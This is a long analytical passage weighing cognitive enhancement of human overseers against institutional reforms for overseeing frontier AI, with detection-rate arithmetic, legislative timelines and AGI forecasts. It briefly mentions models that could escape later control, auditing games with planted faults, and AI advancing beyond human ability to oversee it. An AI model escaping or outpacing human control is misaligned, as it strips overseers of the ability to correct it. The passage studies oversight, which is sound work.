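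He also applies a "reversal test", arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one by chance, so making people more intelligent would probably help. A sceptic could reject the first claim, since less intelligent people might have taken longer to build dangerous AI. Even if the test succeeds, it shows only that enhancement would help, and a funder also needs to know how much.

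This matters most for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as whether to release a model that could escape later control. Much of AI oversight leaves room to correct mistakes, because inspectors can repeat a test and companies can patch a flaw after a near miss. The comparison with alchemy also partly supports institutional reform. Isaac Newton's exceptional ability did not keep him from working on alchemy for decades. Chemists gave it up largely because they measured more carefully and published experiments that others could repeat, and those are partly institutional improvements. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that chemists had centuries to correct their mistakes.

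They think enhancement would still require good institutions. They concede that enhanced researchers might have bad incentives or try to seize power, but expect these problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly and "work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives". They also say that AI development would have to stop before the plan could begin. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the book's website, adds that abler people might design better policies and treaties. Enhancement could therefore improve institutions too, but somebody would have to build a good one before the enhanced people started work.

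### Stimulants and brain implants

Drugs are the only cognitive enhancement an agency could give its current staff right away. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested three drugs on 48 healthy men aged 21 to 36. Sixteen men received methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), 16 received modafinil (a narcolepsy drug) and 16 received caffeine. Each man also took a placebo about a week before or after the drug, and neither he nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. Ninety minutes after taking each pill, the men began tests of memory, reasoning, speed, creativity and attention.

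The researchers made 45 comparisons, and three remained significant after correction for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Men on methylphenidate remembered about 21 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14 on placebo, and felt less tired. Men on caffeine reacted faster in a test of sustained attention. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. None of the drugs significantly improved logical reasoning, which matters most for recognising an unfamiliar flaw. The average reasoning score on methylphenidate rose from 68 to 74 per cent, but with 16 men per drug, the trial was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

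Cognitive-enhancing drugs may help able people least. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (Caviola and Faber, 2015) reviewed earlier studies and found mostly moderate effects, which were larger in people who performed poorly without the drugs. Methylphenidate could even make high performers worse, probably because the brain works best with a moderate level of the chemical messengers that these drugs increase, and high performers may already have that level. The review also found that sleep, exercise and computer training improved cognition roughly as much as the drugs did.

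Modafinil consistently improved attention in that review, a better result than in the trial. It might therefore help a reviewer catch a little more in the sixth hour of reading an agent's logs. But modafinil can also make people overconfident in their judgement, so the gain in attention isn't worth it for someone who signs safety reports. Caviola and Faber also warn that teammates who overestimate the drug's effects may leave the hard work to those who take it.

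Brain implants have no measured gain in healthy people to compare with these. Benson-Tilsen (2024) notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections to the brain, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they enter. Even with enough connections, programmers do not know what a computer should send back to the brain to improve thinking. One reader who had spent years researching the subject replied that Benson-Tilsen undervalued implants, but nobody can yet quantify their benefit.

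### Embryo selection

Embryo selection offers the clearest arithmetic. A couple who go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually end up with several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up thousands of small genetic influences into a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait such as IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, charges about $6,000 for this on top of the cost of IVF, according to Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ gap*. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

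gain = selection intensity × within-family correlation × spread among siblings

Selection intensity is how far the best of a group stands above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. For the best of ten it is 1.54. The within-family correlation expresses how well the score predicts differences in IQ between siblings. Nucleus reports that its newest score explains about 19 per cent of the variance between them, and the correlation is the square root of 0.19, or about 0.44. The spread is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. It is about 10.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, because siblings resemble each other. With ten embryos, the gain is:

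1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6 ≈ 7 IQ points

The same calculation for other numbers of embryos gives these results:

| Embryos | Selection intensity | Best-scoring over average | Best-scoring over worst-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 10.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.2 points | 14.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.7 points | 17.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.1 points | 30.2 points |

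Nucleus advertises a gain of 14.3 points, the figure in the last column. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that the company's own technical document defines this figure as the gap between the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos. But couples who skip the test implant a typical embryo, not their lowest-scoring one, so the benefit is about half as large. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's white paper gives the same halved figures. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. The company said it would appeal.

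Independent estimates fall on both sides of 7 points. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the maximum gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 6 points. Gusev assumes that the best possible score of this kind would explain 14 per cent of the variance within families, a correlation of 0.37, for which the formula gives 6.1. The scores available when Gusev wrote explained only 4.9 per cent, enough for less than 4 points. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the ceiling at 9 points, using data from 2016 and 2017.

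Nucleus's 19 per cent is above Gusev's ceiling, perhaps because the two figures measure different things. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings who had taken a short reasoning test, then adjusted upwards how much the score explained, because a short test measures ability imprecisely. A gain of 6 or 7 points is therefore a reasonable estimate for a couple with ten embryos, but generous for most couples, since Gusev considers ten healthy embryos optimistic.

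The expected gain is also only an average. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more intelligent sibling only about 64 per cent of the time. Gusev adds that when a person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average, which is more than the expected gain. Nucleus tested its score on people of European ancestry, and Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that polygenic scores predict less well for people not represented in the training data. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says that doctors should not yet offer such screening.

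### Gene editing

Selection can only pick from what two parents happen to produce, whereas editing could in principle combine many more favourable variants in one person. Benson-Tilsen aims for people about 105 IQ points (seven standard deviations) above average, who would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. He believes solving alignment in the time available may require people like that.

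Editing adult brains would not achieve this. He optimistically estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood and are no longer active in adults. Editing tools would also reach only some brain cells, and they can damage DNA. Alexander and Swetlitz (2025) report in *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* that Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, two entrepreneurs who had pursued editing adult brains, have since turned their start-up, Bootstrap Bio, towards reproductive cells.

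Changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos is the approach that Benson-Tilsen expects to work. His estimate follows the same logic as the embryo formula. Laboratories might assemble a genome whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average. If the correlation between score and IQ is about one third, the gain is:

10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 IQ points

That is less than half of his goal, and it rests on a correlation measured across the whole population. Such correlations arise partly because genetically similar people often share a region and a social class, which editing would not change. Gusev's figure of 4.9 per cent for differences within families gives a correlation of 0.22 and a gain of 33 points. Nucleus's 19 per cent gives a gain of 65. Nobody knows whether the effects of so many variants would keep adding up in a person genetically unlike anyone who has lived. Natural selection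 may also have acted against some of the variants because they have harmful effects. Benson-Tilsen himself cites "Algernon's law", the rule of thumb that a simple change that made people cleverer would already be common unless it had a drawback.

The main technical obstacle is that scientists do not yet know how to give an edited cell the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control which genes are active as an embryo grows. Legal obstacles are just as large. Mother Jones reports that every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts embryo editing, and Fortune (2025) counts 70 countries that ban it outright or block it by withholding funds. Even so, a start-up called Preventive has raised $30 million to study embryo editing.

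| Method | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Small gains in memory and attention, none shown in reasoning | Controlled trials |
| Brain implants | Unknown | No data on healthy people |
| Embryo selection, ten embryos | 6–7 IQ points | Calculation from sibling data |
| Editing adult brains | At most 30–45 points | Benson-Tilsen's guess |
| Editing reproductive cells | 33–65 points | Extrapolation far beyond the data |

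### From IQ points to detected faults

No study has measured how many more AI faults a person finds for each extra IQ point. The nearest substitute is the correlation between scores on ability tests and job performance, which is usually measured by a supervisor's rating. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of earlier research and estimated this correlation at 0.31. On average, a person who scores one standard deviation (15 points) higher in ability performs 0.31 standard deviations better.

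To turn this into a detection rate, suppose that performance follows a normal curve and that an average reviewer catches half of all serious faults. After a gain of g IQ points, with a correlation of r, the detection rate becomes:

new rate = Φ(r × g / 15)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. A gain of 7 points raises performance by 0.31 × 7/15, or 0.14 standard deviations, and the detection rate from 50 to about 56 per cent. A gain of 45 points raises performance by 0.93 standard deviations and the detection rate to about 82 per cent.

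Researchers disagree about how strongly cognitive ability correlates with job performance. Employers mostly hire people who do well on tests, so their records contain few low scorers, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter corrected for this and arrived at 0.51, but Sackett and colleagues argue that many such corrections were too large. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, 2023) then found a correlation of only 0.22 in data from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average before any correction was 0.16. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and the higher estimates. The table shows how much the estimated gain from enhancement depends on which correlation is right.

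| Gain in IQ | Correlation 0.22 | Correlation 0.31 | Correlation 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 54% | 56% | 59% |
| 15 points | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| 45 points | 75% | 82% | 94% |

Even with the highest correlation, embryo selection adds less than ten percentage points to detection. The bottom row shows a much larger gain, but it lies outside the range of the data. Reviewers of frontier AI are already well above average, and a reviewer with an IQ of 130 who gained 45 points would have 175, a level that hardly anyone in these studies had. At that level, more ability may add less and less to detection, or it may add more if some faults are visible only to people above a certain level. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on the second possibility, and no existing data set can show whether they are right.

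The correlation has other weaknesses as a guide to AI oversight. Part of it may reflect schooling or family background, which a gene edit would not supply. Job performance also includes punctuality and getting on with colleagues, for which intelligence may matter less than for finding a hidden flaw. The real gain could therefore be larger than the table's estimate for the hardest audits and smaller for checking routine logs.

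### Whether intelligence cures bias

A reviewer has to judge evidence fairly as well as understand it, and intelligence seems to help less with fairness. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. More intelligent people do better on many other reasoning problems, but in a 2013 article the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

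Greater ability might even make the bias worse, by helping people to argue their way to the answer they want. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this idea, which they called motivated numeracy, in a study of 1,111 American adults published in 2017. Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 per cent of them improved, compared with 75 per cent of the users, but this is easy to miss because more users improved in total. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers interpreted the results correctly more often.

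Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Their answers also depended on their politics, and skill with numbers seemed to make them more partisan. The most numerate were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it did not, compared with 25 points for the least numerate.

Later studies have weakened that conclusion. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in a large 2021 study with a preregistered analysis plan. People still tended to give the answer that suited their politics, but this tendency did not grow with numeracy in the way Kahan's theory predicts. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. On balance, more ability neither increases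 partisan bias nor removes it.

This matters for AI oversight because many reviewers have something to lose from bad news. If someone as intelligent as Yoshua Bengio played down AI's dangers for years, as he admits, a few more IQ points are unlikely to stop an ordinary auditor from doing the same.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that very clever people deceive themselves, but argues that self-deception becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Someone who understands how viruses spread recoils from a used needle, even though the virus is invisible. People who understood AI well enough might recoil from a dangerous model in the same way. That is plausible for someone who fears for their own life, but less so for someone who would lose a bonus over a bad test result. An adversarial audit tackles myside bias more directly by rewarding people for finding faults.

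### Recruitment, training, teams and AI tools

Agencies can also get abler overseers by ordinary means such as recruitment, which on present numbers is much more effective than embryo selection. Picking the best of ten applicants is also selection from a group, so the same arithmetic applies. If an agency chooses by an ability test alone, the person it hires will on average perform 1.54 × 0.31, or 0.48, standard deviations better than a typical applicant. That raises a 50 per cent detection rate to 68 per cent, three times the improvement that embryo selection offers, and the new employee can start within months.

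Better hiring methods could add more. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* reports Sackett's finding that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may predict performance better than ability tests. An evaluator could also have candidates examine a model with deliberately planted faults, which would directly test the skill the job requires.

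The gain from recruitment, however, depends on having ten serious applicants. An agency that cannot match a frontier developer's pay may get two, and choosing the better of two raises detection to only about 57 per cent. Higher salaries might then improve detection more than any selection test. Some of the gain would also be offset by weaker oversight elsewhere, since an expert who moves from a developer's safety team to a regulator leaves that team with one fewer expert.

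Training is easier when the missing ability is a specific skill. Students in the Nairobi experiment solved more than twice as many problems about rare diseases when they saw numbers of people instead of probabilities, and a reviewer can learn in an afternoon to convert an alert rate into counts. General brain training is less promising. Caviola and Faber found that people improve at the computer tasks they practise, but it is unclear whether this carries over to other work.

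Putting several people on the same audit can also substitute for individual intelligence. If two reviewers each catch half of all faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75 per cent. Three catch 88 per cent, more than the single reviewer with 45 extra IQ points. In practice their mistakes overlap, so the gain is smaller unless they use different methods.

Adding reviewers to a team cannot catch faults that no living person can recognise, which supports the case for enhancement. Suppose that 30 per cent of serious faults are of this kind. A reviewer who catches half of all serious faults is then catching 71 per cent of the recognisable ones. Two such reviewers would catch 64 per cent of all serious faults and three would catch 68 per cent, but no number of reviewers could catch more than 70 per cent. If the unrecognisable share is only 2 per cent, adding a few reviewers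 is nearly always the better choice, but if it is 60 per cent, hiring achieves little. The value of strong enhancement depends mainly on this share, which auditing games cannot measure.

AI tools may raise the limit sooner. In *AuditBench*, varied prompts raised the AI investigator's success rate from 35.5 to as much as 58 per cent. By the conversion used above, a person would need about 28 more IQ points to improve by a similar amount. The comparison is loose because the investigator was an AI, but it shows how much a good tool can help. But tools don't help automatically, as the study of radiologists showed.

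Yudkowsky and Soares would object that such tools work only where somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, the referee knows what the fault is, so developers can improve a tool until it finds the fault. Nobody already knows whether a plan to control an AI far more capable than people would work, so a persuasive but mistaken analysis could look like a good one. This is a serious objection to relying on AI for the final judgement, but a much weaker one to using AI to search records, suggest hypotheses or find examples that a person can then check.

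### The risk of abler people building dangerous AI

Making people more intelligent does not determine what they will work on. Suppose a programme produced 100 exceptionally able adults who chose careers in AI, and 90 went to frontier developers while ten became overseers. The developers would then have 90 more gifted people building the systems that the overseers have to understand. An employer can recruit for a particular post, but parents who choose an embryo and funders who paid for the research cannot control the child's career.

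Benson-Tilsen offers several replies to this objection. He argues that if society steers its cleverest people towards dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that more intelligence would help solve. He also expects many very able people to see the danger for themselves, which would make the warnings harder to dismiss as ignorance. If the leaders of AI companies were more able, they might even stop voluntarily, since they do not want to die either.

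Recent events give some reason to doubt the last of these replies. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction and remained at Anthropic. Researchers who understand the danger can still believe that a rival will build the system anyway, or that they do more good inside the company. They need an agreement that binds every company, which understanding the danger does not by itself provide. How enhancement would affect the overall risk therefore depends heavily on the rules in force when the enhanced people start work.

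Editing embryos would also put the risks on people who had no say. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a baby cannot consent, though he thinks the edits could also make it unusually healthy. Gusev says scientists poorly understand the scores. In one large study, the effects of children's own genes on their test results ran opposite to the effects linked to their parents' genes, and known statistical biases did not fully explain why. Selecting strongly on such a score could change other traits unintentionally. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview feared that only a small share of the world's population would have access, which would widen the gap between rich and poor.

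Strongly enhanced overseers would themselves be hard to oversee. In Gujarat, colleges could check an auditor by taking the same measurement, but ordinary reviewers could not repeat the reasoning of someone far more capable than they are. Benchmarks such as *TASTE* cannot identify an overseer who surpasses present experts. Seeded faults would catch carelessness, but not a clever lie about a fault that only the enhanced overseer could see. The safest arrangement would be to use several enhanced overseers with separate employers and sources of pay, and to reward each for finding what the others missed or concealed.

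## Comparing how soon each option could take effect

No cognitively enhanced overseers exist yet, and an embryo selected today will not become a working researcher until about 2050. Institutional reforms can take from a week to more than five years. Whether either option would take effect soon enough depends on how soon AI could cause a catastrophe.

### How long institutional fixes take

Each delay in the table runs from the event that started the effort, such as a scandal or a first bill, to the date the change first applied.

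| Change | Start | First applied | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops lifelong non-disparagement promises | Press report, May 2024 | May 2024 | About a week |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | July 2002, in stages | 8 months |
| Illinois audit requirement | Enactment, July 2026 | 2028 | About 18 months |
| California's SB 53 | Earlier bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
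| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduction, May 2025 | Not passed | Almost 19 months so far |
| Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat | End of the experiment, 2010 | January 2015 | About 4 years |
| EU audit reform | Consultation, October 2010 | June 2016 | 5 years 8 months |

Companies can change their own policies fastest, as OpenAI did with its non-disparagement promises. A funder can use this speed, since an agreement on access or audits needs only the consent of the company and the evaluator. But unless a contract prevents it, a company can drop a policy as quickly as it adopted it.

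SB 53 was almost as fast once Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, taking effect on 1 January 2026. But the effort began in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 succeeded partly because it is less demanding, without the third-party audits that SB 1047 would have required. Wiener expects that audits could return under California's next governor, and anyone who wanted them in 2024 has already waited almost three years.

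The federal whistleblower bill has stalled even though it has bipartisan support and would cost the government little. Anyone relying on a bill like this should allow for the possibility that it never passes.

Sarbanes-Oxley shows how fast Congress can move after a scandal. The House passed a version in April 2002, but the effort slowed until the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud on 25 June. President George W. Bush signed the Act five weeks later. Its provisions took longer to take effect. The new accounting oversight board began limited inspections of the largest audit firms in 2003, and large companies did not need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls until late 2004, almost three years after Enron's collapse.

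The EU took much longer to reform auditing after the 2008 financial crisis. The European Commission opened a consultation in 2010 and proposed a law in 2011. The EU adopted the law in 2014 and began to apply it in 2016. Companies that had kept the same audit firm for between 11 and 20 years could keep renewing its contract until 2023. If a rotation rule for AI auditors took as long, starting today, it would first apply in 2032 and would not reach some companies until 2039.

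### Laws in force but not yet enforced

A law does not necessarily begin to change behaviour on the date it takes effect. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, because the law gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach of its safety rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that about five weeks before the law took effect, the attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. The state office that receives incident reports had put contact details on a website but had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead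 Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still described California as being at the beginning of implementation. The state had not yet decided how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be or how to sort incident reports by urgency. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, which gives companies reason to hope SB 53 will not last.

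The EU's AI Office moved faster, sending its first binding requests for information within four weeks of gaining its powers. But it gained those powers five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In Gujarat, the board approved repeat measurements in 2012 and had not begun them seven years later. To estimate when a law will take effect in practice, a planner should add perhaps a year to its starting date, and more if the enforcing agency has no technical staff. Paying for such staff before the law starts may save more time than lobbying for an earlier starting date.

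### International rules

Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts in a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). In late November, two leaders set out timetables for catching up.

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they could learn from one another.

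A week later the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". Governments would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and quickly report incidents, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI must serve the public good. Burnham hopes the G20 group of the world's largest economies will sign it at a summit in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

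After an agreement in November 2027, each country would still have to write its own rules. If that took as long as it took to get from the first bill to SB 53 taking effect, the rules would begin to apply in October 2029. The United States may not take part, since Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Parts of Burnham's plan can start sooner because they need no treaty. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute is also offering to evaluate companies' models and help other countries.

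### How long enhancement takes

Stimulants work within hours, but the other methods would take many years.

| Method | When it could help overseers | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Now | Nothing |
| Brain implants | Unknown, probably not before the mid-2030s | Many more connections, then learning how to use them |
| Editing adult brains | Unknown, perhaps decades | Slow experiments, one after another |
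| Embryo selection | 2047–2052 | Childhood and education |
| Editing reproductive cells | 2057–2062, if the technique takes ten years to develop | Research, then childhood and education |

A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 would be born in the autumn of 2027 and might finish a first degree in 2049. A doctorate would take several more years. Even after this wait, the expected gain from embryo selection is only a few IQ points.

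Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), on whether advanced AI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, disputes that enhancing adults is the obvious choice for anyone in a hurry. Scientists can already study the effects of genes by comparing the DNA and abilities of living people, but they have no such data for changes to adult brains. A researcher who tries something on one volunteer may wait a year for a single result, and practice on the tests can distort even that. Animals are little help, since nobody can measure their intelligence in a way that carries over to people.

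Adult brains have also lost some of their flexibility, and a volunteer might need years to develop the new ways of thinking that a treatment made possible. If adult enhancement required ten rounds of two-year experiments, it would take 20 years, about as long as raising a child. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to enhance adults if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project, because an effort that large could run several lines of research at once.

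For brain implants, he expects each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes to take several years. Getting from fewer than 10,000 connections to more than a million takes at least two such increases. If each takes four years, suitable hardware would exist around the end of 2034, and researchers would then have to find out what signals to send.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work. One of the shortest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

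Their main evidence is METR's recent estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI helps with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent.

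Other forecasts leave more time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives wide odds on when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, describes a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a standing panel's latest answers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

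| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | – | About the end of 2027 | – |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | – | 2042 | – |
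| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

The panel's median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Combined with a median date of 2050, that implies a roughly 60 per cent chance that a child selected today could start work before AGI arrives. The chance is less than 25 per cent on Alexander's figures and almost zero on those of the AI Futures Project. Few funders would make the same choice across that whole range, so they have to decide which forecasts to trust.

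The wording of a question can move the answer by more than half a century. The researchers in the survey gave a median date of 2098 when the question was about AI being able to automate every occupation, instead of every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such framing effects and of bias in who takes part. The survey's organisers think it included too few people from frontier developers, who know more about unpublished progress but may also have reason to believe in their company's product. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers.

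Recent experience counts against the late dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI most, and AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The expert panel also answered before the evidence of late 2026 was available. It was asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is built.

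There are also reasons to doubt the earliest dates. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew far more slowly than short-timeline forecasts had predicted. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

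These forecasts also change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. A plan based on one forecast could be out of date before newly hired staff are trained.

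Overseers may also have less time than any of these dates suggest. The British AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although it was highly uncertain. That could happen before AI can do everyone's job.

### The dispute over whether enhancement comes too late

Critics have long argued that biological enhancement would take too long. In 2023, the online essay *We have to Upgrade* guessed that people could substantially enhance their minds in about 15 years but would keep control of AI for only about six. It favoured brain implants and suggested that more money and researchers might close the gap. One reader replied that genetic methods would take decades and would matter only if advanced AI were a long way off. Another put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero.

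Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this, writing that genetic enhancement of future children will be "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But he thinks nobody has made a convincing case for being more than 80 per cent sure that it will. In his view, today's AI systems got most of their skill by copying what people had already worked out, and remain well behind people at forming new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because writing code is not what holds that research back.

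This part of his case is weaker than it used to be. Ziosi and colleagues describe striking advances in mathematics within a year, and an open problem has no existing solution to copy. METR's estimate also suggests that AI already speeds up research overall. Still, someone could reject his view of current AI and remain less than 80 per cent sure that AGI will arrive by 2041.

His stronger argument is about what even a small chance of long timelines is worth. Suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is then (1 − h)ᵗ. If enhancement would make the world safe after 50 years, and extra funding brought that forward to 40, the funding would help whenever AGI would otherwise have come in between:

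benefit = (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

If h is 5 per cent a year, the benefit is a reduction in extinction risk of about 5 percentage points. If h is 10 per cent, which makes AGI more likely than not within seven years, the reduction is still about 1 percentage point. If h is 30 per cent, the reduction is less than one in a million.

Someone unsure which rate is right should average the benefits. With an 80 per cent chance of the 30 per cent rate and a 20 per cent chance of the 5 per cent rate, the average benefit is still about 1 percentage point, nearly all of it from the less likely 5 per cent rate. The calculation assumes that enhancement eventually works, that AGI would be fatal if it came first and that funders can save a full decade. If they saved only the first of those ten years, the average benefit would be about 0.13 points.

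Benson-Tilsen also argues that funders should consider how they collectively divide their money. Each may reasonably choose the field that seems most urgent, but if all do so, the slower field gets almost nothing. He asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up enhancement. The first few workers in a promising field usually achieve more than the next few in a crowded one, though his numbers are rhetorical and a field may be empty for good reason. The argument for enhancement is weaker when the alternative is independent auditing, which has only a few hundred specialists.

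He adds that if AGI is five years away, little anyone does may help, so effort is better spent where it can change the outcome. This argument holds only if alignment is as hard as he believes. A regulator who thinks ordinary audits can prevent many disasters has more reason to focus on the next five years.

Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement, but they write on the If Anyone Builds It website that it is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They argue that even people well beyond Einstein's level could not solve alignment quickly while companies competed to build the next system. A large number of them would need years or decades, so governments would have to shut down frontier AI development first.

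Their condition partly settles the dispute, because it makes today's timelines less important than whether a halt happens and how long it lasts. A halt would itself be an institutional achievement, since inspectors with the abilities people have now would have to confirm that nobody was secretly training a frontier model. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore needs effective overseers decades before enhancement can supply better ones.

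### What could change the dates

A pause in AI development would give every slow option more time, but enhancement would need a very long pause. Suppose gene editing took ten years to develop and the first children were born in 2037. If they started work at 22 and then needed ten years to solve alignment, the pause would have to last until 2069. Benson-Tilsen points out that a pause also needs a plan for what to do with the time. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as making the pause a year longer. It is uncertain which takes less effort, but one reader of *We have to Upgrade*, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, thought that extra effort would gain more time if it went into delaying AI.

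Institutions could make good use of a much shorter pause. Two years would have been enough for California to go from a vetoed bill to a law in force, and for an evaluator to train new staff.

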